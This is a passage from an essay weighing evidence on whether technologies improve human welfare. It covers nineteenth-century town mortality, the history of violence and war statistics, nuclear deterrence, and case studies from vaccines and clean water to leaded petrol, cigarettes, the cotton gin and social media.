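The timing of scarlet fever fits the rise in child deaths well, but the disease may not have caused enough deaths at first to explain the whole rise. If child deaths rose from 76 to 96 per 1,000, the additional deaths were about a fifth of the new total. Scarlet fever caused only 7% to 9% of deaths at these ages in Manchester, Glasgow and Perth around 1840. If its share was similar elsewhere, it explains less than half of the initial rise. By the 1850s and 1860s it caused 13% to 15% of such deaths nationally, which could explain about two-thirds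 of the increase. Davenport agrees that other causes probably contributed.

Szreter and Mooney (2021), in *Scarlet fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends*, called this evidence "frail and inconclusive". They objected to Davenport's method of estimating life expectancy and argued that scarlet fever did not strike in the right places at the right times. Davenport (2021), in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, replied that Szreter and Mooney's own method also shows no dramatic fall in life expectancy in the 1830s and 1840s, and gave new evidence that scarlet fever was already a major killer of children in both towns and the countryside.

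Davenport seems to have the better case on whether industrial towns suffered a crisis specific to them, but Szreter and Mooney could still be right about the councils. Scarlet fever may explain why deaths rose in the 1830s, and bad housing and dirty water may still explain why Liverpool's death rate was high in every decade.

### Coal smoke

Smoke is a harm that historians can trace to industrial technology itself. Nobody measured air pollution in the 1850s, so Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon estimated it. For each of 581 districts in England and Wales, they multiplied the number of people working in each industry in 1851 by the coal that industry used per worker. They then compared these estimates with death rates.

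Beach and Hanlon found that more people died in places just downwind of heavy coal users than in similar places just upwind. They used wind direction to separate the effect of coal smoke from the effects of poverty and dangerous jobs, which might also have raised death rates in districts with many furnaces.

*Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy* (Beach and Hanlon, 2018) estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in coal use (roughly the difference between an average district and a fairly smoky one) raised infant mortality by 6% to 8%. It attributes about a third of the extra mortality in towns to industrial smoke. *Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates* (2018), the Economic History Society's summary of this work, reports that smoke cut life expectancy by more than 5% in Manchester, Sheffield and Birmingham, which is at least a year and a half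 at the life expectancies in the table.

The wind comparison is persuasive, but it may not isolate the effect of breathing smoke. If smoke made houses downwind cheaper, poorer families may have moved there, and some of them would have died young wherever they lived. The estimates also leave out smoke from household fires.

Hanlon estimates in *Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century* that the growth of industrial coal use between 1851 and 1900 reduced life expectancy by at least 0.57 years. Average life expectancy in Davenport's seven towns rose by about six years over the same period, so coal smoke slowed the improvement but didn't reverse it.

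### Machines, crowding and disease

Towns were deadly long before they had factories. In mid-eighteenth-century London, between 300 and 400 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, compared with about 235 in Liverpool and Manchester around 1840. Davenport credits part of this improvement to smallpox control, first by isolation and inoculation and later by vaccination.

Even so, people who moved to a town were usually moving somewhere more dangerous. If, for example, babies born in villages live 42 years on average and those born in towns live 33, the national average is about 40 years when a fifth of babies are born in towns. It falls to 37.5 when half are, even though neither place has become less healthy. Life expectancy in England and Wales stopped rising between about 1820 and 1870 while towns grew very quickly, and the growing share of people living in towns can account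 for some of the pause.

Whether technology is to blame for these deaths depends on what industrialisation is compared with. Factories drew people into crowded places, so crowding was one of the effects of industrialisation. But a town with the same factories and better drains would have lost fewer children, so some of these deaths could have been prevented without giving up the factories. A deadlier strain of scarlet fever would probably have killed many children even without cotton mills, though ships and trade helped to spread it. Any factory that burned coal in the usual way, however, produced smoke, no matter how well the council governed.

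The cause of the fall in American heights is harder to identify. Komlos attributes it to farming that lagged behind other industries, rather than to harm done by machines. Better farm machinery helped end the resulting food shortage. Disease could also have stunted children, but French conscripts grew steadily taller in the decades when more young children were dying in Paris and Marseilles.

### Records that are still missing

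To settle the dispute about height, historians would need measurements of a whole population born between about 1820 and 1860, or of a random sample of it. Nobody knows of such a sample for Americans. More records of volunteers and prisoners won't help much unless historians can also learn about the men who stayed out of the army and prison.

For the towns, the most useful discovery would be burial records listing age and cause of death for the same parts of Manchester, Liverpool or Leeds from about 1810 to 1850, together with good population counts. If deaths rose mainly among children aged one to four, and from scarlet fever, Davenport would be right about the large towns as well. If they rose mainly from diarrhoea and typhus, and more in towns that spent little on public health, the evidence would favour Szreter and Mooney. Historians could further test the damage from smoke by comparing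 a district's yearly death rates before and after a large coal user opened or closed there.

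## Weapons and deaths from violence

Weapons are made to kill, and people have become far better at making them. The number of violent deaths depends partly on lethality, meaning how many people a weapon can kill, but also on how often people fight and how large the largest wars become. These factors can move in opposite directions, so more lethal weapons don't necessarily lead to more violent deaths.

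Suppose a region has ten wars a century and each kills 100,000 people. A new weapon then frightens governments into fighting half as often, but it gives each war a 2% chance of killing 100 million. In nine centuries out of ten no such war happens, deaths fall from a million to half a million, and a historian living at the time would conclude that the weapon had made people safer. Averaged over many centuries, however, deaths rise to more than ten million a century.

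### Foragers, farmers and states

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations. Closely related species tend to kill their own kind at similar rates, so the researchers used our place in the mammal family tree to predict that other humans would cause about 2% of human deaths. The actual share was close to that in the Palaeolithic, before farming, clearly higher in the Iron Age and the Middle Ages, and below 2% in the modern period. Rates were high in chiefdoms, which were settled societies with rulers but no state, and low in states.

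*How violent was the pre-agricultural world?* (Thomson and Halstead, 2023) looks more closely at the period before farming. In a 2022 version of the work, Thomson and Halstead reported signs of lethal violence on 1.7% of almost 13,000 forager skeletons from the early Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago, and on 5.2% of almost 12,000 skeletons of early farmers. Many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, so they raised the estimates to 3.4% of all deaths for foragers and 9.2% for early farmers. They then used the death rate of recent foragers, roughly 3% a year, to convert these shares into yearly risks of 103 violent deaths per 100,000 people for foragers and 277 for early farmers.

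Thomson and Halstead call this evidence very unreliable, and the adjustments involve a lot of guesswork. About half of the forager skeletons come from California, and only 154 are more than 14,000 years old. The conversion also assumes that farmers died at the same overall rate as foragers. Still, the threefold difference appears before and after the adjustment for hidden wounds. Current Archaeology's *The ‘peaceful Neolithic’ is dead* (2023) also describes growing evidence of mass killings among the first farmers of western Europe, whom archaeologists once thought peaceful.

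Better weapons probably don't explain the increase. Thomson and Halstead attribute it to warfare between groups, which nomads could avoid more easily because they had no stores or fixed home to leave behind. Farmers who left their grain and fields risked starving. If this explanation is right, farming was a technology that made people more violent.

Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), and the military historian Azar Gat think instead that people were very violent long before farming and became less so as states formed. Pinker estimated that violence caused around 15% of deaths in prehistoric small-scale societies. Thomson and Halstead think this is much too high for foragers, mainly because many of the societies used to calculate it farmed. The average across 29 societies without states is nearly 500 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, but for nomadic foragers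 alone it is around 120.

Gat's best counterexample is Australia, where people lived by foraging and had no states until the British arrived. He argues that they fought often and killed many, though other scholars dispute this. Nomads may also have made up a smaller share of prehistoric foragers than most archaeologists assume.

The anthropologist Douglas Fry describes the long-run pattern as n-shaped, with violence rising as people began living in settled societies and falling later. The evidence seems to favour this shape over a steady fall. But Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans*, finds it unclear whether violent death rose or fell between the first settled societies and about 1300. After that, homicide in Europe clearly declined.

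Modern people have mostly been less likely than foragers to die violently, but the difference was much smaller in the twentieth century than in the early twenty-first. Thomson and Halstead estimate that foragers died violently at 1.4 to 1.7 times the twentieth-century rate and at least 13 times the rate of 2000 to 2019. They add that modern medicine saves many people whose wounds would have killed a forager, so it isn't obvious that people in the twentieth century attacked one another less. The lives saved are a real gain in welfare, but that gain should be credited to medicine rather than to a decline in violence.

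### Why one war can reverse a trend

The Correlates of War data, the most widely used list of modern wars, cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed 7,900 soldiers in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large wars account for much of the total deaths.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that the larger wars fit a power law, a pattern that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s. In the fitted version,

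P(deaths > x) ∝ x^(−0.53)

for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Multiplying x by ten divides the probability by 10^0.53, or about 3.4. So when we compare wars with others ten times as large, the larger ones are less than a third as common but cause about three times as many deaths in total. If human heights followed a power law with the same average as now, Clauset calculates, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order could go on for a long time before learning much about the average.

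Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, found an even wider spread in death tolls across 565 conflicts since AD 1, counting civilians as well as soldiers. The median conflict killed 40,000 people, and the mean was more than a million. By their figures, the Second World War accounts for about an eighth of all the deaths. They argue the recorded mean is probably too low, because a sample from a distribution this skewed usually misses the worst events that could have happened.

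A single war could therefore cancel the modern decline. On Thomson and Halstead's figures, the violent death rate from 2000 to 2019 was at most about 8 per 100,000 people a year. If the rate stayed there for the rest of the century, except for one war that killed a tenth of humanity, that war would add an average of 100 per 100,000 a year over the century. The total would be about 108, slightly above the estimate for foragers. A war that killed 1% of humanity would add only 10, which would more than double the century's rate but leave it far below that of foragers.

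Wars become very large mainly by escalating, according to Clauset, Walter and colleagues in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). They compared battle deaths from one year to the next in wars between 1946 and 2008, and found that a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. These equal odds still increase the expected number of deaths. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and is equally likely to kill 10,000 or 100 in its second, the average for the second year is 5,050. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating. The evidence on wars between states is thin, since only 18 in the data lasted more than a year.

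### Did war decline after 1945?

No war since 1945 has been nearly as large as the Second World War. Clauset tested whether this "long peace" could be due to chance by simulating many alternative histories. Each simulation kept the years in which the 95 wars began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95, so the chance that a war would be large stayed the same over time. Clauset then counted the large wars, defined as those in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

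| Period | Large wars that began | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | about 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

In 62% of the imaginary histories, at least one 64-year stretch had five or fewer large wars. The long peace would therefore not be unusual if the danger of war were constant, and it would have to last about a century beyond 2003 before this test could distinguish it from luck. If the danger has not changed, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

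Such a test can easily miss a real change, as Clauset acknowledges. A model in which wars with more than five million battle deaths became impossible in 1945 would also fit the data, because no war since then has come close to that size. The test shows that we can't yet infer a decline in the largest wars from their sizes and dates alone, but it isn't evidence that the danger has stayed the same.

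In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel also object to the data. Before 1920, the Correlates of War list generally includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it leaves out the Opium Wars. These omissions make the nineteenth century look much more peaceful than it was, and almost as peaceful as the period after 1940 in the table above.

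A newer list, Project Mars, contains 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the rate of 1800 to 1950, about 82 wars should have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be less than one in 10,000. Among wars that killed more soldiers than the median of 4,178, about 40 would have been expected and 28 occurred. The chance of so few would be about 3%.

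The evidence of decline does not extend to the largest wars. By the list's lower estimates, ten wars before 1951 and four afterwards each killed more than 100,000 soldiers in action, a rate of one every 15 years in both periods. Spagat and colleagues note that with so few cases even a large decline would be hard to detect. So conventional wars have probably become less frequent since 1950, but nobody has shown this for the very largest ones, which cause most of the deaths.

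Dividing deaths by world population makes the decline look stronger. A war that killed a million people in 1820 killed about one person in 1,000, while today it would kill one in 8,000. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, so that population growth in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) examined 570 wars of all kinds and found that the choice of measure greatly affects the result. With raw deaths, the estimated probability that war had declined never rose above 37% on average across different sizes of war. With deaths per person, it was at least 66% for the period since 1947.

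Both can be right, because they concern different questions. Deaths per person better measure how much danger people have faced, which is what matters for their welfare. Raw numbers are better for judging whether governments have become less inclined to fight.

Cirillo and Taleb are more sceptical of any trend. They report that conflicts killing at least 20 million people have come 252 years apart on average, or 73 years apart when death tolls are scaled to today's population, so several decades without one are little evidence of a decline. They note that in 1858, after nearly forty years of peace, the historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that war was steadily declining in Europe. Their warning about large wars seems right, but other researchers can't check the numbers because the data aren't public. The warning also doesn't affect the evidence that smaller wars have become rarer.

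Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), an account of the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead*, reports his estimate of a 13% chance that within a century a war will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. The estimate assumes 50 wars per century, which implies that each new war has about a 0.3% chance of growing that large. But it extrapolates beyond the data, since battle deaths in the Second World War came to less than 1% of the people then alive. The true chance could be much lower if governments stop escalating as the stakes grow, or higher if newer weapons let wars grow faster.

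Battle deaths are also a poor measure of the harm war does. About 100,000 soldiers were killed in action in the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, but historians think tens of millions of people died. Spagat and colleagues note that disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War. If disease now accounts for a smaller share of war deaths, battle deaths understate the improvement. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* suggests that war still causes many indirect deaths. Between 1990 and 2017, countries in conflict had about 19 battle deaths per 100,000 people a year, while their civilian death rate was about 310 per 100,000 higher than in countries at peace. Countries at war are often poor already, so war didn't cause all of that gap.

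### Guns and the Atlantic slave trade

The lists of modern wars begin too late to cover most of the violence of the Atlantic slave trade. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships between the early 1500s and the 1860s, and nearly two million of them died on the crossing. About half the captives left Africa in the eighteenth century, when Europeans were also selling guns there. The historian Joseph Inikori estimated that West Africa imported roughly 300,000 to 400,000 guns a year in the second half of that century.

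Many historians think the gun and slave trades each made the other grow. A ruler with muskets could raid a neighbour, sell the captives to European traders and buy more muskets. The neighbour then needed muskets too, and selling captives was one of the few ways to pay for them. The spread of guns is therefore not evidence that they made people safer.

Guns didn't start the slave trade. Traders had taken about two million people by 1700, well before they sold firearms on a large scale, and the demand came from plantations and mines in the Americas. Some African states also fought for reasons that had little to do with selling captives. Guns probably made the raiding worse, but it's hard to know by how much. Nobody counted the people who died in the raids or on the march to the coast, so the long-run death rates leave them out.

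### Nuclear weapons

The two atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945 killed well over 100,000 people. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since, and nuclear-armed states have avoided all-out war with one another.

Supporters of nuclear deterrence think large wars became less frequent because weapons became much more lethal. They argue that if each side can still destroy the other after being attacked, neither can gain by starting a nuclear war, and both have reason to avoid smaller clashes that might lead to one.

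The history of the Korean War partly supports this. Spagat and colleagues cite historians who conclude that the war came dangerously close to the use of nuclear weapons. Before the war, American planners had hardly considered fighting a limited war, and some officials thought a nuclear war could be won. Afterwards, American and Soviet leaders tried harder to contain their conflicts. Fear of nuclear weapons was one reason for this caution, but both sides had also learned in Korea how damaging an attempt to seize territory could be. The two powers still supported wars in poorer countries, where many of the people killed were neither American nor Soviet.

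Deterrence works only if nobody uses the weapons by mistake, and there have been several alarming incidents:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.
- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
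- In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded data from a training exercise.
- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

It's hard to know how close any of these incidents came to disaster. If there were 20 and each had a 5% chance of leading to a nuclear explosion or war, the chance of getting through all 20 without one was 36%. If each had a one in a thousand chance, it was 98%. Some safeguards failed in these incidents, but other safeguards, or the people on duty, caught the error.

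Eighty years without nuclear war limit how large the yearly risk could have been, but not by much. The table is based on the assumption that the risk is the same every year.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

Eighty years without nuclear war would be unlikely if the yearly risk were 4%. But they are only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%, so someone who thought these two risks equally plausible in 1945 should still take both seriously. The record may be even less informative than this because, as Cirillo and Taleb note, a nuclear war in 1960 could have left nobody to discuss the question.

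This uncertainty makes it impossible to say whether nuclear weapons have saved lives on balance. Suppose there would be one war as deadly as the Second World War every century without them. That war killed about 3% of the people then alive, counting civilians. If a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, deterrence saves lives on average only if the chance of a nuclear war is below about 6% per century, or 0.06% a year. Eighty years without one can't show whether the risk is that low. If a nuclear war could also end civilisation for good, the losses Ord describes would make the acceptable risk lower still.

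### What made people safer?

In Europe, homicide fell while weapons improved. Homicides averaged about 13 per 100,000 people a year between 1425 and 1825, compared with one or two for much of the twentieth century. Guns became far more accurate and quicker to fire over that time, so people must have tried to kill one another much less often, unless better medicine accounts for nearly all of the decline. The usual explanation is that governments gained enough control to punish killers and settle disputes in court. This fits Gómez and colleagues' finding that states have lower rates of violent death than chiefdoms. Our World in Data's *Data review* likewise finds that societies without states were more violent on average, though their rates varied widely.

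States can also organise killing on a scale that no chiefdom could, and technology affects how many people they put in danger. Van Weezel cites research linking railways to larger armies after 1859 and guided missiles to smaller ones after 1970. A more accurate weapon can therefore reduce deaths if governments need fewer soldiers to use it.

Writers who think war has declined for lasting reasons usually point to democracy, trade and international institutions. The evidence is best for democracy. Democracies almost never fight one another, although political scientists still disagree about why. The evidence for trade is weaker. An earlier study linked it to fewer deadly clashes between states, but *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated the analysis for full-scale wars and found no clear effect. But full-scale wars are so rare that such a study could miss a moderate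 benefit.

Braumoeller thinks international orders, such as the alliance of Western democracies after 1945, keep peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely. Spagat and colleagues also credit United Nations peacekeeping and the end of most colonial wars for the decline in violence. If these explanations are even partly right, technology doesn't deserve most of the credit. It did help, through medicine and perhaps deterrence, and governments needed roads, writing and printing to enforce their laws. But people used similar tools to organise conquest and the slave trade.

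The fall in violent death gives only limited support to a prior that new technologies benefit people. It's some evidence that societies can learn to control dangerous tools, but European governments took centuries to bring homicide down, and each failure of control killed relatively few people. A single failure with nuclear weapons could kill more people than all the wars since 1945. The average death rate so far is a poor guide to the risk from such a technology, and a forecaster would learn more from how quickly governments have brought earlier weapons under control.

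## Vaccines, leaded petrol and other technologies taken one by one

Weapons are a poor test of the claim that most individual technologies have raised human welfare, because people design them to hurt others. Farming and industrialisation are not much better tests, because each combined thousands of inventions. Researchers have also measured the effects of some much narrower technologies.

### Vaccines

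In 1974, when the World Health Organization began a programme to bring routine vaccination to every country, fewer than 5% of children received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By 2019, 86% did.

Epidemiologists estimate that vaccines against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths in the fifty years after 1974, 146 million of them among children under five. Measles vaccine prevented 94 million of the deaths. In total, the vaccines added about 10.2 billion years of healthy life, including years that people would otherwise have lived with disabilities such as paralysis from polio. They also account for about 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality over the same period.

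Nobody can observe a world without vaccines, so these figures come from 22 models of how the diseases spread and kill. The researchers compared deaths with the vaccination that has taken place since 1974 to the deaths expected without it. They assumed that food and medical care would have improved anyway, which lowers the estimate, because a well-fed child is more likely to survive measles. They didn't allow for parents and governments finding other ways to protect children. They gave no overall margin of error, but even an error of fifty million deaths would leave a very large benefit. The total leaves out smallpox eradication and COVID-19 vaccines.

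Vaccines have sometimes done harm. In 1955 the American firm Cutter Laboratories failed to kill the virus in some batches of polio vaccine, and those batches paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Doctors noticed within weeks, and the firm withdrew the vaccine.

### Clean water

American cities began filtering their water at different times in the early twentieth century. In 2005, David Cutler and Grant Miller used these differences to estimate how many deaths filters and chlorine prevented in 13 cities between 1900 and 1936. They compared the change in a city's death rate when it began treating its water with the change in cities that had not yet done so. They attributed nearly half of the fall in deaths to clean water. *Erratum* later corrected how they had calculated this share.

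*Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) extended the comparison to 25 cities and the years up to 1940. It found that water filtration cut infant mortality by 11% to 12%. In a city where 150 of every 1,000 babies had been dying, that would mean about 17 fewer deaths per 1,000. Chlorination, sewage treatment and rules about milk had no clear effect on overall mortality.

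Anderson, Charles and Rees also report that 79 of 410 counts of infant deaths in the original data had been copied wrongly, and that correcting them reduced the estimated effect on infants by two-thirds. Using consistent population figures halved the estimated effect on total deaths.

In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Cutler and Miller (2022) accept the clear errors and agree that the effect on infants was smaller than they had thought. But they still attribute 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration, down from 43% in their original estimate. Much of the remaining disagreement concerns population figures and years in which a city filtered its water for only a few months. A city with 2,000 deaths, for example, has a death rate of 20 per 1,000 if its population is 100,000 but 18.2 if it is 110,000, and an error of that size could easily be mistaken for the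 effect of a filter.

Filtration was therefore a clear benefit, but it may not have been the main reason child deaths fell in cities. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, the critics' summary of their research, reports that filters cut deaths from diarrhoea among children under two by 15% in the cooler months but had little effect in summer, when such deaths surged.

The averages also don't show who gained. Chlorination had no visible effect on mortality among white infants but cut it by 9% among Black infants, perhaps because Black families were less able to boil water or because more Black infants were undernourished.

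### High-yield crops

Norman Borlaug's wheat was one of many crop varieties that plant breeders released in poor countries from the 1960s. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) relied on the fact that breeders improved some crops earlier and more successfully than others. They compared yields of improved and unimproved crops across 90 developing countries, and found that wheat and rice gained most, while cassava and sorghum gained little. They then estimated how much each country should have benefited, given the crops it already grew, and compared this with changes in its income and population.

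The new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If they had arrived ten years later, income per person in these countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, a loss of $1,273 a year. In the least developed countries the loss would have been only $392, partly because the early breeding programmes did little for the crops and climates of much of Africa.

The income estimate is less certain than the yield estimate. It depends on the assumption that countries growing wheat and rice would not have pulled ahead for other reasons, but many of them were in Asia, where industry was also spreading.

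Unlike the plough in the Malthusian valley, the new seeds seem to have slowed population growth. Gollin and his co-authors estimate that delaying the seeds by ten years would have added 223 million people by 2010, because families had fewer children as they became richer. A study of more than 600,000 children in 37 countries also found that infant mortality fell by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from 18%, as the seeds spread. Poor households gained most, and overall the decline amounted to 3 to 6 million fewer infant deaths a year by 2000, according to UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*.

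Some harms appeared later. *The unintended child health consequences of the green revolution in India* (Menon, 2013) found that babies were more likely to die in their first month if their mothers had been exposed to fertiliser chemicals in water just after conception. *The Curse of Plenty* (Sekhri and Shastry, 2024) found more diabetes among men born after the new crops arrived in the Indian districts that adopted them most, possibly because people ate more of the cheap staples. These harms are probably much smaller than the benefits.

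### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922 because it stopped engines from knocking. Drivers got smoother and more powerful engines, but everyone near a road breathed the lead. The makers said they had no alternative, although they knew alcohol also prevented knocking.

The danger of leaded petrol was apparent almost at once. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes an outbreak of poisoning at a New Jersey refinery in which most of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. New York City banned the fuel for more than three years, and in 1925 the makers stopped production for nine months. Production resumed after a one-day hearing that year at which many experts warned of the likely effects on public health (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

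The United States began to phase out lead in petrol in 1975, partly because it was poisoning children and partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. By 1995, the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by more than 90%. But 117 countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002, according to the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Algeria, the last of them, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the hearing.

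McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost an average of 2.6 IQ points to lead, or 824 million points in total. By their estimate, those born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9. They used blood tests taken from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016, and estimated blood lead for children born earlier from leaded petrol sales. They then applied earlier findings on how many IQ points children lose at each level of lead.

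A loss of 5.9 IQ points would hardly be noticeable in most individuals, but if a whole generation loses that much, the share scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, rises from about 2.3% to 5.4%.

McFarland and his co-authors counted lead from every source, including paint and pipes, so *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* goes too far in attributing all of the 824 million to leaded petrol. Petrol was the largest source for most of the period, however, so it probably caused most of the loss.

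Lead also harms adults. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021) used an exemption that let racing cars keep using leaded fuel, and found that races increased lead in the air and deaths among elderly people. They estimated the damage at more than $1,100 for each gram of lead added. This figure can't apply to the years of heavy use. Around 1970, American petrol contained more than 200,000 tonnes of lead a year, so at that rate the damage would have been about $220 trillion annually, more than the world's current annual output. Each additional gram probably does less harm when people already have a lot of lead in their bodies, as McFarland's team also assumed for IQ.

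Banning leaded petrol stopped new exposure but didn't undo the damage. McFarland and his co-authors expect that Americans alive in 2030 will still be missing a combined 709 million IQ points. *Historical Atmospheric Lead Concentrations (1960‐1974) and Memory Problems Half a Century Later* (Brown, Lombard and colleagues, 2025) compared lead in the air of American districts with memory problems among older people born in the same state. The odds of memory problems were higher in places that had more lead in those years, though these places may also have differed in other ways.

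### Machine-made cigarettes

In 1881 James Bonsack patented a machine that could roll about 120,000 cigarettes a day, the output of forty or more skilled workers. Cigarettes became cheap, and companies advertised them heavily. The average American adult smoked about 50 a year in 1900 and more than 4,000 a year in the early 1960s.

Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer came only in 1950, nearly seventy years after the invention of the cigarette-rolling machine. The disease usually takes decades to develop, so doctors in 1920 saw many new smokers but few of their cancers. A study begun by Richard Doll and Bradford Hill in 1951 followed more than 34,000 male British doctors for fifty years. Men who kept smoking cigarettes died about ten years earlier on average than those who never smoked. Those who quit at 60 gained back about three of those years, and those who quit at 30 gained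 back nearly all of them. It's hard to see how other differences between smokers and non-smokers could explain why men who quit earlier lived longer.

Epidemiologists estimate that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century. Many of them would have smoked pipes or hand-rolled cigarettes without Bonsack's cigarette-rolling machine, so the machine did not cause all of these deaths. Smokers enjoy smoking, but a large majority say they wish they had never started.

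### The cotton gin

The harm from Eli Whitney's cotton gin is much harder to measure. American cotton output rose from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about four million in 1860. Over the same period, the number of enslaved people rose from 700,000 to nearly four million. During those decades, owners and traders forced about a million people to move from the older slave states to the cotton lands further south and west, and many never saw their families again.

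The growth of the enslaved population is a poor measure of what the cotton gin did. A population of 700,000 that grows by 2.5% a year reaches almost four million in seventy years, and most of the increase came from births. Many of these people would have been born even without the gin, so its effect on them depends on whether they would otherwise have been enslaved, and for how long. In the 1780s, northern states were beginning to abolish slavery and tobacco was exhausting the soil in Virginia. Cotton gave owners a strong financial reason to keep slavery and extend it to new land.

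The cotton gin was one of several causes of slavery's expansion. British mills wanted the cotton, the government took the land from Native Americans, and the historian Angela Lakwete has shown that planters already had other kinds of gin. But even a small contribution from the gin would have done great harm. If it delayed freedom by ten years for two million people, they lost 20 million years of liberty in total. Much of the benefit went to mill owners and people who bought cheap cloth.

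### Social media

Researchers can test the effects of social media more directly by paying people to stop using it. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who deactivated freed up about an hour a day and became less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

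A much larger experiment by Allcott and co-authors, published in 2025, covered about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Leaving the platform for six weeks instead of one improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. The Facebook gain would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

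These effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. The experiments also included only adults, and each person left while most of their friends stayed. Someone who quits Instagram on their own may miss invitations, but if everybody quit, people might invite one another in other ways. Luca Braghieri and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying Facebook's early spread from one American college to the next. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their college.

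Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked students how much they would have to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average answer was $59 if other students stayed, but on average they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. If their answers were sincere, many students used a product they would rather nobody used, so its popularity doesn't show that it made them better off. On present evidence, social media is a mixed case that modestly harms adults' moods on average, and its effects on children are still disputed.

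### What separates the good cases from the bad

| | Who bears most of the known harm | When the harm became clear | What stopping achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Recipients of faulty batches | Usually within weeks or months | Prevents further cases |
| High-yield crops | People exposed to farm chemicals, some consumers | After decades | Farmers can use less fertiliser and keep the seeds |
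| Leaded petrol | Children near traffic | Within two years for workers, about fifty for children | Blood lead falls, but lost IQ does not return |
| Cigarettes | Smokers | After about seventy years | Quitting early avoids most of the loss |
| Cotton gin | Enslaved people | At once | Owners gave up slavery only after a civil war |
| Social media | Users, perhaps also non-users | Still disputed after twenty years | One person can leave, but their friends remain |

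Economists usually worry most about harm to people other than the buyer, because the buyer has no reason to avoid it. Leaded petrol and the cotton gin did this kind of harm. Cigarettes mostly harmed smokers themselves, but the harm came so late that they couldn't learn from experience, and by then many were addicted.

Early warning isn't enough either, because the victims may lack the power to get the harm stopped. Everyone near a cotton plantation could see how enslaved people lived, but enslaved people had no vote and the law treated them as property. The first victims of leaded petrol were workers, and its makers could present their deaths as a factory safety problem. With the polio vaccine, by contrast, the parents of paralysed children and their doctors could see what had happened, and the government had strong reasons to listen to them.

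The cases suggest that people correct a harmful technology quickly when its victims can recognise the harm and have the power to stop it. This resembles Acemoglu and Johnson's view of wages, but the evidence is only a few examples, not a random sample.

### Is direct help a sign of safety?

Manheim expects a technology to do good from the start if it helps people directly, and to do harm first if it changes production or shifts power. Vaccines and water filters fit the first case, and the cotton gin fits the second almost perfectly.

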